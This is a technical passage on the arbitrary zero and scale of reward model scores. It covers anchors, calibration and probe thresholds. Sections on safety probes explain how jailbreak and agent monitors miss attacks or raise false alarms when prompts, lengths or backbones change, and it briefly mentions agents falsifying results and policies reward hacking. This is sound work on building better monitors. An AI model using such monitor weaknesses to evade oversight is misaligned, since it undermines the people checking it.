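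Of the 18 anchored results, 11 are better than the best baseline in the same row, two are equal to it and five are worse. On PPE-P, a second benchmark on which none of these models exceeded 62%, seven are better, three are equal and eight are worse. Beating the best of three baselines is demanding, and most anchored models did beat the plain Gaussian model, but their largest gain over it on PPE-P was 2.2 points. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref did better on PPE-P with the plain Bradley–Terry loss (59.3%) than with the DeepSeek Flash anchors (58.2%).

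Fixing the zero and the unit can't by itself explain the gains in accuracy, because two models that differ only in b(x) or c(x) have identical accuracy. The gains must come from steadier training or from extra information in the anchor labels. The judges that supplied those labels score 93.1% (Skywork), 86.1% (DeepSeek Pro) and 81.7% (DeepSeek Flash) on RewardBench, so the anchored models were partly learning to imitate judges that were usually better than the baselines.

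The pattern across rows fits this explanation. Skywork, the most accurate source, gave the best or tied-best result in all four rows for the smallest models. The gains nearly vanished for the 8-billion-parameter model trained on HelpSteer2, whose Gaussian baseline was already more accurate than both DeepSeek judges. A useful control would be a Gaussian model trained with only one of the two thresholds, which would receive similar information about quality but whose scale would remain undetermined.

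The same reasoning applies to picking the best of several responses to a prompt. The anchored models beat the baselines there too, and Skywork's labels again give the best results.

Reinforcement learning, by contrast, depends on the size of the rewards. Fang and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter language model with PPO on 20,000 prompts and used a larger reward model, UltraRM-13b, as the ground truth. With anchored rewards, the policies kept scoring well and avoided the early decline seen with plain Gaussian and majority-label rewards. Harm from an unstable unit could explain this difference. But the anchored reward models were also more accurate, and every run used the same KL penalty regardless of the size of its rewards, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the unit from that of accuracy.

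The method seems to tolerate missing anchors. With half of the anchor labels removed, the smallest anchored models still beat nearly all the baselines on RewardBench. This is encouraging for labeling costs, but half of the labels still covers thousands of responses, and accuracy doesn't measure whether the zero and the unit have stayed fixed.

### Conventions that look like anchors

Some apparent anchors are conventions. Like the sum-to-zero rule, they hold whatever the facts are, however precise they look.

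*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) estimates how reliably an agent picks the option with the highest expected utility. The estimate, α, plays the same role as the rationality coefficient β and also trades off against the scale of the utilities, so Helzner sets the utility of the worst outcome to 0 and that of the best to 1.

This makes α well defined, but only relative to a list of outcomes. Suppose an agent values money in proportion to the amount, and the log-odds of its choices rise by 0.05 for every dollar of difference. In a study with outcomes from $0 to $100, α is 5. In a study with outcomes up to $1,000, α is 50, although the agent hasn't changed. So Helzner compares values of α only within studies that use the same outcomes. Similarly, a utility of 0 only marks the worst outcome on the list, which may still be a good one.

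Adding choices between gambles with stated probabilities makes the agent's utilities identifiable in principle, but in the study, a realistic number of choices reduced uncertainty about the utilities by less than 1%.

A convention can also change what a model should do. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, assign a cost to a wrong answer on each of 15,000 questions, so that an error about medication can count for more than one in algebra. Language models looked at four questions at a time and picked those where an error would do the most and the least harm. Lei and colleagues fitted Bradley–Terry scores η to these choices and converted them into costs:

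L = 2 · e^(η − median of η).

The median question therefore has a cost of 2, compared with a gain of 1 for a correct answer. Lei and colleagues acknowledge that the absolute unit "requires an explicit modeling choice" and justify theirs with a psychology finding that people weigh losses about twice as heavily as gains. That finding comes from choices about money, so it gives a reason to choose 2 but does not measure harm.

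The choice matters because the benchmark subtracts 2 for refusing a question that has an answer. If a question is certain to have an answer, a model should attempt it when its chance of being right is at least (L − 2)/(1 + L), where L is the penalty for a wrong answer. This threshold is zero for the median question, so the model should answer however unsure it is. If the median penalty were 4, the model would need a 40% chance of being right.

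The median also fixes only one of two unknowns. Like reward gaps, the scores η depend on how consistently the judges choose. If the judges were half as consistent, every η would halve, and every ratio between costs would shrink to its square root. The costs now run from 0.07 to 104.7, so the ratio between the highest and lowest would fall from about 1,500 to 1 to about 38 to 1. Lei and colleagues compared the ranking of 1,500 questions with the judgments of 25 people and found a correlation of 0.71. This is good evidence for the order of the costs but not for their unit, because a rank correlation stays the same if every cost is doubled or squared.

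### Money as a measuring stick

Money looks like a better anchor because its unit means something outside the study. If a model is indifferent between an outcome and receiving $5,000, it remains indifferent under any affine change to its utilities. Receiving $0 is also a natural zero, since it changes nothing.

When Mazeika and colleagues estimated how language models trade off human lives, they included sums of money among the outcomes to sharpen the estimates of the other utilities. In the experiment on saving people from terminal illness, however, nearly all the sums ranked at the bottom of the list. They could still help to estimate the utilities of other outcomes, but they couldn't put a price on a life, because no sum in the study ranked as high as saving one.

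Extending a dollar scale far beyond the sums used to fit it is risky. Suppose the fitted utility of receiving X dollars is 0.2·ln(X) − 3. Then $1,000 has a utility of −1.62 and $1 million has a utility of −0.24. If saving a life has a utility of 1, its dollar equivalent is $485 million, far more than any sum that was offered. An error of only 0.2 in the utility of the life would multiply or divide that amount by 2.7.

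The critic who reworded the questions about saving lives also found that the fitted utility of $600,000 was sometimes higher than that of $800,000, probably because the estimates were noisy. Because the rewording changed the value of cash relative to lives, a price in dollars holds only for the wording that produced it. A more basic worry is that the language models in these studies never spend the money, whereas people know what a dollar buys them.

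### Absolute ratings

The most direct anchor is a rating scale with points labeled in words. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), annotators rated the helpfulness of both responses in each pair from 0 (not helpful) to 4 (perfectly helpful), then chose the better response and said how much better it was.

Because ratings fix b(x), a model trained to predict them gives scores that mostly stay between 0 and 4 and mean the same thing across prompts. A developer can use such a model to keep every response that scores above 3. By contrast, the best Bradley–Terry model's scores on RewardBench's responses ranged from −33.50 to 2.654. Wang and colleagues conclude that such scores can be interpreted only by comparison with the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

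That Bradley–Terry model was first trained to predict ratings from 0 to 4. Further training on comparisons moved its scores off that scale. Wang and colleagues then extrapolated the weights to exaggerate the effect of the comparison training, which may have stretched the scores further. An anchor works only while it remains part of the loss, as it does in Fang and colleagues' joint training.

Anchoring caused little loss of accuracy. The model trained only on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0 on RewardBench, against 92.7 for the best Bradley–Terry model trained from scratch. Training on ratings first and then on comparisons raised the score to 93.7, and the extrapolation raised it to 94.1.

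Ratings lose detail, however. Annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs where both responses had the same helpfulness rating. Five levels are too few to separate responses that differ slightly, so two excellent responses both get a 4 even if one is better. The usual squared-error loss also treats the step from 0 to 1 as equal to the step from 3 to 4, which the wording of the scale doesn't guarantee. Comparisons supply the detail that ratings miss, which is a good reason to collect both.

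### Graded comparisons and drifting standards

Asking how much better one response is sounds like a way to get the benefits of both, but it doesn't fix the zero. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, model labels such as "slightly better" and "much better" by placing thresholds on the difference between two rewards:

P(label is k or lower) = σ(ζ_k − (r(A) − r(B))),

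where ζ_k is the threshold above level k. Only the difference enters the formula, so b(x) is as free as before.

The thresholds don't fix the unit either, because the model learns them from the data, so they are additional unknowns. The thresholds of Fang and colleagues supply information because they are fixed numbers. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if every difference falls in the right interval, multiplying all the rewards and thresholds by the same number above 1 always lowers the loss. They penalize large thresholds to stop this growth, and the penalty then sets the unit.

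This affects one of their main results. They report that when the graded model ranks a pair wrongly, the average gap between the two rewards is 0.501, compared with 3.827 for a plain Bradley–Terry model, and they treat the 87% drop as a sign of much milder errors. But the two models' gaps are in different units, and the penalty keeps the graded model's gaps small. Dividing each model's gaps by its typical gap on all pairs would make them comparable. The number of errors doesn't depend on the unit, and it fell from 433 with the Bradley–Terry model to 282 with the graded model.

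Learned thresholds do have an advantage if annotators' standards change. Afsharrad and colleagues moved labels by one level in up to 100% of the training data to imitate annotators who misuse the scale. Average accuracy on RewardBench stayed between 0.808 and 0.846, compared with 0.843 with the original labels, because the thresholds moved with the labels.

A model that adapts in this way can't distinguish better responses from more generous annotators. With fixed thresholds, however, a change in people's standards looks like a change in quality. In the earlier table, raising those standards by 0.5 lowered the inferred r from 0.5 to 0, exactly as a real fall in quality would.

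Having annotators rate a few of the same responses again in every new batch would show whether a change in ratings comes from the annotators or from the responses. Since the repeated responses stay the same, a lasting change in their average rating must come from the annotators. One repeated response can show a shift in standards, and two of different quality can also show that people have begun to use more or less of the scale. The repeated responses should come from the middle of the scale, because a response that everyone already gives the top rating can't be rated higher when people become more generous.

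## Calibration data: turning scores into probabilities and thresholds

A score is calibrated if the probabilities it gives match observed frequencies. For example, 70% of the responses rated 70% likely to be correct should be correct. Developers use calibration data to fit a small function that converts a network's scores into probabilities, or to choose a threshold. Neither step changes the network, whereas the threshold labels that Fang and colleagues add to the training loss do.

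### Three ways to fit the curve

Temperature scaling divides the score z by a single number T, so that p = σ(z/T), and the developer picks the T that best fits the calibration data. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) fitted T to the answers of Gemma 3 12B on 40,000 two-option questions and got 3.3. With that T, a gap of 3.3 between the logits of the two options means 73% confidence instead of 96%. The fit minimized the expected calibration error, which is the average difference between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence.

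Platt scaling fits two numbers, a and b, in p = σ(a·z + b), which is logistic regression with the score z as its only input. Isotonic regression can fit any curve that never falls. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025), a paper on reward models that score each step of a solution, describes the usual algorithm, which averages neighboring labels that are out of order. Suppose six responses, sorted from lowest to highest score, have the labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. The third and fourth are out of order, so both get 0.5, and the fitted probabilities are 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. The fit assigns probabilities of exactly 0 and 1 based on only two labels each, so isotonic regression needs many more labels than Platt scaling.

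The table shows which distortions each method can undo with unlimited labels. The true log-odds that a response is correct are ℓ.

| Raw score | Temperature scaling | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2ℓ (wrong unit) | yes, T = 2 | yes | yes |
| ℓ + 3 (wrong zero) | no | yes, b = −3 | yes |
| ℓ³ (curved) | no | no | yes |
| −ℓ (wrong sign) | no | yes, a = −1 | only if the curve may fall instead |
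| ℓ + b(x) (a different zero for each prompt) | no | no | no |

All three methods fail on the last row because each is a function of the score alone. If a score of 2 corresponds to a probability of 90% on one prompt and 30% on another, a function of the score can't return both.

### Preferences and correctness

What a calibrated probability predicts depends on the labels used to fit it. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) fits a temperature T to the difference d between two responses' rewards, so that σ(d/T) predicts which response people prefer. It fits T on 11,026 labelled pairs and tests it on 11,535 pairs with different prompts. This sets the scale of the reward relative to the noise in people's choices, but it can't determine the shift b(x), which cancels in d.

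Adding Platt's intercept wouldn't help either. The probabilities that A beats B and that B beats A must sum to 1, and σ(a·d + b) + σ(−a·d + b) equals 1 only if b is 0. A nonzero intercept would measure a bias towards whichever response comes first.

A model that predicts preferences with calibrated probabilities may also be poorly calibrated on quality. Suppose two answers to a question are both wrong, and 90% of annotators prefer the one with clearer prose. A model that predicts 90% is calibrated on this comparison, even though the probability that the preferred answer is correct is zero.

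Estimating the probability that a response is correct requires labels on individual responses. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) measured calibration for individual responses on RewardBench, sorting them into bad, normal and good. The expected calibration error was 26.7% for the baseline, Qwen-2.5-32B, and 5.2% for the paper's best model. Accuracy also rose from 69.6% to 90.9%, so much of the improvement in calibration probably came from a better model rather than a better conversion of its scores into probabilities.

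### Annotators who disagree

A probability can also describe how a group's preferences are split. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single reward function with a small weighted set of reward functions. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses A and B, the total weight of the functions that score A higher equals the share of annotators who prefer A.

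Suppose three equal groups rank three responses, from best to worst, as A, B, C; as B, C, A; and as C, A, B. Two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are all equal and predict 50% for each pair. An equally weighted mixture of three reward functions, one for each ranking, reproduces all three shares exactly.

Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of functions needed for an average squared error of ε is at most proportional to 1/ε, regardless of the number of annotators. Finding a perfect set is computationally intractable in general, so they train reward models one at a time, fitting each to the error left by the earlier ones and then readjusting the weights.

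On four datasets, sets of two to four models had a lower error than any single function that always sides with one response, and the gains tapered off at about six. Such a function is a fairly weak baseline. If 70% of people prefer A, a function that always picks A has a squared error of 0.09 on that pair, while a Bradley–Terry model that predicts 70% has an error of zero. The stronger arguments for the method are cyclic preferences like those above and that each function can train a policy with a coherent point of view.

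Pairwise calibration uses only the order in which each function ranks the responses, so each function's zero and unit can be arbitrary on every prompt. This avoids those ambiguities without resolving them, but it adds another, because different mixtures of rankings can produce the same pairwise votes. If half the annotators rank the responses A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A, every pair splits evenly. The same happens if half rank them B, A, C and half rank them C, A, B. Yet B is nobody's favorite in the first population and the favorite of half the people in the second. Halpern and colleagues accept that the true mixture of views can't be recovered from pairs, and aim only for some mixture that matches the votes.

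### When positive cases become rare

A calibrated probability holds for the mix of positive and negative cases in the calibration data. Suppose half of those cases are positive, and a certain probe score means a 90% chance of being positive. Positive cases must get this score nine times as often as negative ones, for example 9% of the time against 1%. Now suppose the probe is used where only one case in a hundred is positive. At the same rates, 9 of the 100 positives and 99 of the 9,900 negatives among 10,000 cases get the score. A case with that score then has a 9 in 108 chance of being positive, or about 8%.

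The correction is to lower the intercept, as for any probe trained on balanced classes, here by ln 99, or about 4.6. If the new base rate is unknown, it must be estimated. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, point to two standard methods for such shifts: Saerens and colleagues adjust a classifier's outputs to a new base rate, and Lipton and colleagues use the classifier's own predictions to detect and correct a change. Both methods assume that the distribution of scores within each class stays the same and only the class proportions change.

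### Thresholds from benign data

Many probe developers choose a threshold by fixing the false-positive rate, the share of benign cases that the probe flags, without converting scores to probabilities. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, define this threshold as a quantile of the probe's scores on a set of benign prompts. For a 5% rate, it is the score that 5% of the prompts exceed. With 1,000 benign prompts, that threshold lies just below the 50th highest score.

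This rule needs no harmful examples, and it doesn't depend on the probe's units, since any increasing transformation changes the scores and the threshold in the same way. The false-positive rate doesn't depend on how common harmful prompts are, but the fraction of alarms that are correct does. A probe that flags 1% of benign prompts and 60% of harmful ones is right in 38% of its alarms if one prompt in 100 is harmful, and in 0.6% if one in 10,000 is.

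*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives a minimum number of benign examples for setting a threshold. If the threshold is the highest score among m independent benign cases, the chance that it is too low to keep the false-alarm rate within 5% is 0.95^m, which first falls below 5% at m = 59. The same calculation gives 299 cases for a 1% rate and 2,995 for 0.1%. One of Gao's four test settings had only 23 independent benign cases, too few to certify even a 10% rate, so the procedure set no threshold there.

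The calibration cases must also be the units that matter to the operator. A monitor that checks an agent ten times during a task, with a 5% false-positive rate each time, raises a false alarm on about 40% of harmless tasks if the checks are independent. Calibrating on the highest score in each task avoids this.

A good ranking doesn't guarantee useful detection at low false-positive rates. AUROC averages over all thresholds, while the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate depends only on the highest-scoring benign cases. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught 56.8% of the falsifying runs at a 2% false-positive rate and 18.9% at 1%.

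### What happens to the threshold on new data

Tehabsim and colleagues trained a linear probe on each of four chat models to detect jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training. They set the threshold for a 5% false-positive rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, and applied it to benign prompts from real users in ToxicChat and WildChat. The last two columns give the share of jailbreaks caught, averaged over twelve types, with the Dolly threshold and with a new one set on ToxicChat.

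| Model | Benign ToxicChat prompts flagged | Benign WildChat prompts flagged | Jailbreaks caught, Dolly threshold | Jailbreaks caught, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 19.8% | 23.2% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3 | 12.4% | 17.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 25.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | 15.2% | 76.5% | 40.3% |

Every false-positive rate is at least double the target. Chance in a sample of 200 could explain rates up to about 9%, but these are all higher. The threshold was too low because it was set on Dolly prompts, which scored lower than real users' prompts. The probes had trained on other Dolly prompts as benign examples. Setting the threshold on ToxicChat instead brought the false-positive rates close to the target, but the probes then missed many more jailbreaks. Much of the detection under the old threshold had come from flagging more prompts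 of every kind.

Gao found a similar gap in AgentDojo, which tests agents against malicious instructions in tool results. Thresholds meant to give a 10% false-alarm rate produced actual rates of 18.7% to 20.0%. A probe with an AUROC of 0.92 detected none of the 38 unsafe cases at the threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate.

Prompt length can have the same effect. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The Google DeepMind team chose thresholds on short validation prompts, weighting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. One linear probe scored each prompt by the highest value that a running average reached anywhere in it. It flagged 1.01% of short benign prompts and 13.55% of long benign prompts, which averaged more than 900,000 tokens. A longer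 prompt gives the running average more chances to exceed the threshold.

A probe that instead averaged over the whole prompt had the opposite problem, flagging only 0.5% of long benign prompts but missing 99% of the attacks buried in long ones. No single threshold suits both short and long prompts if length changes the score. Kramár and colleagues changed the probe to take the highest weighted average over windows of ten tokens, with learned weights. Its false-positive rates were 0.7% on short prompts and 1.23% on long ones.

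A classifier can also flag less live traffic than its threshold was set to flag. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set the thresholds of two of Anthropic's classifier systems to flag 0.1% of WildChat, and on live traffic the systems flagged 0.073% and 0.038%. Their final system, which uses a linear probe as its first stage, ran alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month without acting on its verdicts. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. Nobody labelled that traffic, but false alarms can't have exceeded 0.05% of it, because every false alarm is a flag.

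A threshold can also become outdated when the model changes, even if the data stay the same. Shire and Kim froze linear probes and their thresholds, set for a 1% false-positive rate, then replaced the underlying language model with its next version. Among 18 combinations of update and dataset, the false-positive rate at least doubled in ten and at least halved in one. The largest increase, from 1.01% to 15.12%, occurred between the base version of Mistral-7B and its instruction-trained version, while AUROC fell by only 0.0058. In the case where the rate at least halved, detection of harmful prompts dropped from 74% to 37%.

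The false-positive rate changed mostly because the zero and unit of the scores changed. Using only the new mean and standard deviation of the benign scores, Shire and Kim reproduced the change in the rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of 63 test cases. Using the new mean alone, they did so in 73%. Rescoring the stored benign prompts with the new model and recomputing the threshold quantile returned the rate to within 2% of its target, with no new labels.

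Unlabelled live traffic is a riskier reference because the threshold then depends on the share of harmful prompts. If a developer keeps the threshold at the same rank within the traffic and that share rises from 1% to 5%, harmful prompts fill the top ranks and push the threshold up. On one of the two datasets, detection then fell to between 20% and 23%.

### Why one curve is not enough for a reward model

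The right curve for converting a reward into the probability that a response is good differs between prompts and can change while the policy trains, so a developer can't rely on one curve fitted once for all prompts. Fitting a curve also requires absolute labels, which are expensive.

Open-ended writing often has no labels. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes a reward term that penalizes a model for misplaced confidence, but acknowledges that the term needs correct answers, which such tasks usually lack. Where labels exist, a small number may be enough to fit a curve with one or two parameters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026), a guide for practitioners, recommends refitting the temperature on 50 to 200 labelled examples after a shift, and estimates that this typically recovers 80% to 90% of the lost calibration. This is a rule of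 thumb, and it depends on the shift preserving the ranking. That many labels is also too few to fit separate curves for many kinds of prompt, because a success rate near one half measured on 50 labels has a standard error of 7 percentage points.

Separate curves matter because pooling can hide large errors. If responses that score 2 are correct 90% of the time on arithmetic and 30% of the time on medical questions, and the calibration data contain equal numbers of each, the fitted curve gives 60%, which is correct on average but 30 points too low for arithmetic and 30 points too high for medical questions. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that thresholds transfer poorly between datasets, which suggests that real reward models have such differences.

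One remedy is to calibrate by group. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) uses a frozen value network to classify responses as correct or incorrect. Before training, the method samples responses of known correctness from the starting policy and fits a separate offset for each tenth of the range of response lengths. It then sets the threshold so that the share of responses classified as correct equals the true share. This removes bias that varies with length, but not shifts between prompts whose answers are equally long. Removing those shifts requires labels for every prompt.

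Training the policy changes the responses that the calibration curve has to cover, which can make the curve inaccurate even if the policy only improves. By the base-rate calculation above, a score that corresponds to a 50% chance of being correct when the policy is right 30% of the time corresponds to an 84% chance when the policy is right 70% of the time. Training can also lead the policy to produce responses that the reward model overrates. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that because the reward model learns from the starting policy's responses, ordinary training may miss the best policy even with unlimited data.

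Its remedy is to retrain the reward model in stages, giving more weight to old comparisons that resemble the current policy's responses, which requires no new labels. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) describes repeated human labelling during training as often intractable. It also adapts the reward model to the policy's current responses, and reports faster training. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) updates the reward model on the policy's own groups of responses and calibrates a second output to each group's mean reward. This is calibration in a weaker sense, because it only makes the second output consistent with the model's own rewards, which could all be too high.

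*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) gives good evidence that calibration can survive a change of policy. Its reward is a probability of correctness, calibrated once on other models' answers and then frozen. Over 100 steps of reinforcement learning on Qwen3-1.7B, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy, which was measured by checking 25,600 responses per run against an answer key. The evidence comes from a small model, a short run and questions with definite answers, where there is less room to please a judge without being right. The better reward also improved the policy less than one might expect, because in 57% of groups all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong, which left almost nothing to learn from.

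Fresh labels help only if they cover the responses that training will make more common. Suppose 0.1% of a policy's responses have a flaw that the reward model overrates by 4 points. If the KL penalty coefficient, λ, is 0.5, the optimal policy multiplies their probability by e⁸, about 3,000, relative to equally good responses, so they make up 75% of its output. A sample of 500 responses from the policy before training has a 61% chance of containing none of them, so recalibrating on that sample would probably not correct the error.

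*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) found that recalibrating the judge on samples from the current policy left reward hacking in place, both in clinical note writing and in a controlled test of sycophancy. Collecting the same kind of labels on samples from a different distribution reduced it. This distribution, called the "envelope", was chosen to cover the outputs on which later training would concentrate.

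### Errors that survive calibration

Temperature scaling and isotonic regression never reverse the order of two scores, and Platt scaling reverses either all pairs or none. If a reward model ranks a fluent wrong answer above a plain correct one, it will still do so after calibration, and the policy will still learn to write the fluent one. Group-specific offsets can reorder responses from different groups but not responses within the same group. If a probe can't separate the classes at all, calibration assigns the base rate to every case, which is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling the classes apart.

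Calibration also can't show that a probe reads the intended quantity. Suppose long answers in the calibration data are correct 70% of the time and short ones 40% of the time. A probe that detects only length can be perfectly calibrated by outputting 70% for long answers and 40% for short ones. More labels of the same kind would only confirm these percentages. As with the probes that read Alice's opinions, exposing the error requires cases where length and correctness don't match, in this example long answers that are wrong.

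## Why the remedies weaken for nonlinear networks

Anchors and calibration data use a limited number of labelled items to fix the scores of many unlabelled ones. A linear scorer on fixed features has few unknown parameters, so a few anchors can determine its score on every prompt. A neural network is more flexible, so the same anchors may determine its score only on prompts that resemble the anchored ones.

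### A linear scorer

Suppose two numbers describe each response: x, the length of the prompt in thousands of words, and q, the number of the user's requests that the response meets. A linear scorer computes

score = a·q + m·x + b.

Comparisons between responses to the same prompt determine a but not m or b, because m·x + b cancels. This shift varies with the prompt but has only two unknowns, so two anchors are enough to determine it. Suppose the comparisons give a = 1, and we know from another source that a response with q = 1 to a prompt with x = 1 is worth 1, and that a response with q = 2 to a prompt with x = 3 is worth 2. Then m + b = 0 and 3m + b = 0, so m = b = 0, and the score is q on every prompt, whatever its length.

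A linear scorer on d features has d weights and an intercept, so d + 1 suitable anchors fix it completely. The resulting score is unique but can still be wrong. If people judge answers to very long prompts by a different standard, the scorer will be wrong on those prompts, and it has no free parameters left to correct the error.

### Two networks that agree on every label

Neural networks are often built from units that compute max(0, z), a function called ReLU, which is flat up to a certain point and then rises. One such unit is enough to break the argument above. Let network 1 compute q and network 2 compute

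q + 2·max(0, x − 4).

The extra term depends only on the prompt, so the two networks predict the same result for every comparison between responses to the same prompt. The term is also zero for prompts of up to 4,000 words, and both anchors are within that length.

| Response | x | q | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (anchor) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B (anchor) | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 6 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
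| D | 6 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Both networks predict that people prefer C to D 73% of the time. A rule that accepts responses scoring above 3 accepts both C and D under network 2 and neither under network 1. Collecting more anchors on short prompts or more comparisons of C with D wouldn't distinguish the networks.

An anchor on C would separate them, but it would fix the shift only for prompts of that length. Three ReLU units can make a triangular bump that is zero at x = 4 and x = 6 and 2 points high at x = 5, which anchors at 4 and 6 would miss. Bounding the shift between anchors therefore requires an assumption about smoothness. If the shift can change by at most 1 point per thousand words, a prompt 2,000 words from the nearest anchor has a shift within 2 points of the anchored one. For a real network, we usually don't know that limit, or even which direction leads away from the anchors.

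The Gaussian reward model also has a free function c(x). Suppose one network gives a response r = 0.5 and s = 1, and a second network multiplies both by 1 + max(0, x − 4). At x = 6, the second network gives the response r = 1.5 and s = 3. Both networks predict that 69% of labels will put the response above a threshold of 0, but for a threshold of 1 the first predicts 31% and the second 57%. Neither comparisons within a prompt nor anchors on shorter prompts (x ≤ 4) can distinguish the networks.

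Training a probe only on negation constrains it very little, since a flexible probe can reach zero loss with any yes–no property of the question. Reward models also often have to score responses unlike those in their labelled data, because training a policy keeps changing the responses it produces.

### How far apart real networks end up

*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models separately on the same preference data and compared their scores for the same preferred responses. On four benchmark datasets, the variance between models ranged from 3 to 14, with an average above 4. A variance of 4 is a standard deviation of 2 points, and a 2-point gap between two responses would mean an 88% preference. Because the variance was computed from raw scores, shifts that leave preferences unchanged can inflate it, as they do in ensembles. The variance of the gap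 between preferred and rejected responses would have measured how much the models disagreed.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's experiments give a better idea of how much b(x) matters. They asked how much a reward model's selection of the top 30% of responses could improve if each prompt's scores were shifted by the best amount in hindsight, without reordering the responses within a prompt. For their six reward models, the gain was 0.36 to 0.48 rating points. Reordering the responses within prompts as well would have added only 0.035 to 0.055. The shifts therefore accounted for about nine tenths of the possible improvement. Hindsight exaggerates this, because each response had only one rating and the best shifts would also fit noise in the ratings.

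Simple corrections recovered almost none of it. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski fitted a formula that weighted a prompt's average score on generated responses separately from each response's distance from that average. Fitted on one half of the prompts and tested on the other, it changed the average rating of the selected responses by −0.011 to +0.018. They also fitted an extra output that predicted a correction from the prompt. The best of these methods gained 0.024 points, with an interval that included zero. A few fitted parameters are enough if the error in b(x) follows a simple rule, but here it evidently didn't.

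In their results, retraining one configuration also reversed the order of 15% to 19% of response pairs within prompts, which shifts and changes of scale can't explain.

### Scale can move between layers

A linear probe's unit of measurement depends on the length of its weight vector. In a deeper network, the size of the weights in any one layer doesn't determine that unit. For example, a hidden unit with an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3 turns an input of 1 into 3·max(0, 2) = 6. If the incoming weight is multiplied by 10 and the outgoing weight is divided by 10, the output is still 0.3·max(0, 20) = 6. The same is true for every input, because max(0, s·z) = s·max(0, z) for any positive s. Functions with this property are called positively homogeneous. Each hidden unit has its own free s, so a layer of 4,000 units has 4,000 free scales.

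A penalty on the squared weights sets the unit for a linear probe because doubling the scores quadruples the penalty. This works less well when the features can also change and the penalty covers only the last layer. The network can then raise the scores by enlarging the features, which doesn't increase the penalty. The hidden states grew in a similar way in the reward models that Hong and colleagues studied.

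Penalizing every layer helps, but less as the network gets deeper. In a chain of L layers with one weight each, the product p of the weights sets the score. The squared-weight penalty for a given p is smallest when every layer has the weight p^(1/L), which gives a penalty of L·p^(2/L). Doubling the score then multiplies the penalty by 4 with one layer, by 2 with two layers and by only about 1.15 with ten.

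One response is to fix the free scales by a rule. *Scale redundancy and soft gauge fixing in positively homogeneous neural networks* (Terin, 2026) adds a penalty on the squared difference between the logarithms of each hidden unit's incoming and outgoing weight lengths. In the example above, the unit with weights 20 and 0.3 is equivalent to one with both weights equal to √6 (about 2.45), for which the penalty is zero. This is soft gauge fixing because the penalty favors the balanced version without enforcing it.

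Terin tested it on a network with one input and 20 hidden units, which had to learn a wavy curve from noisy points. 200 random rescalings of the trained networks changed the outputs by about 10⁻¹⁷, which is rounding error. The table shows the average squared error for different penalty strengths. The validation points covered a wider range of inputs than the training points, and their errors are given with the standard deviation over random seeds.

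| Strength of penalty | Training error | Validation error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.536 | 0.517 ± 0.004 |
| 0.05 | 0.531 | 0.516 ± 0.004 |
| 0.1 | 0.528 | 0.522 ± 0.013 |
| 0.2 | 0.524 | 0.542 ± 0.041 |
| 0.5 | 0.518 | 0.63 ± 0.16 |

The gain at a penalty strength of 0.05 is smaller than the variation between seeds, and stronger penalties did worse on validation. Essentially every function has a balanced version with zero penalty, so this choice of gauge shouldn't affect which function is best. However, it did affect which function a finite training run reached.

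At a learning rate of 0.02, Terin classed ordinary training as unstable and training with a penalty of 0.2 as stable. But training with the penalty gave higher validation errors at all three learning rates tested (0.525, 0.542 and 0.568, against 0.515, 0.517 and 0.521). These are toy results, and many language models use smoother functions than ReLU, for which the rescaling isn't exact. Even where it is exact, balancing the weights doesn't change the network's output, so it can't determine what a reward of 3 means.

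### One score, many backbones

A reward model usually has a large network, the backbone, that turns a prompt and response into a hidden state h, and a linear head W that turns h into a score. For any invertible matrix V, a backbone that outputs Vh with the head WV⁻¹ gives the same score. For example, if h = (2, 1) and W = (1, 1), the score is 3. Replacing the first entry of h with the sum of both entries gives (3, 1), and the matching head is (1, 0). The score is still 3, but the head now gives the second entry zero weight, even though that entry still contributes to the score through the sum.

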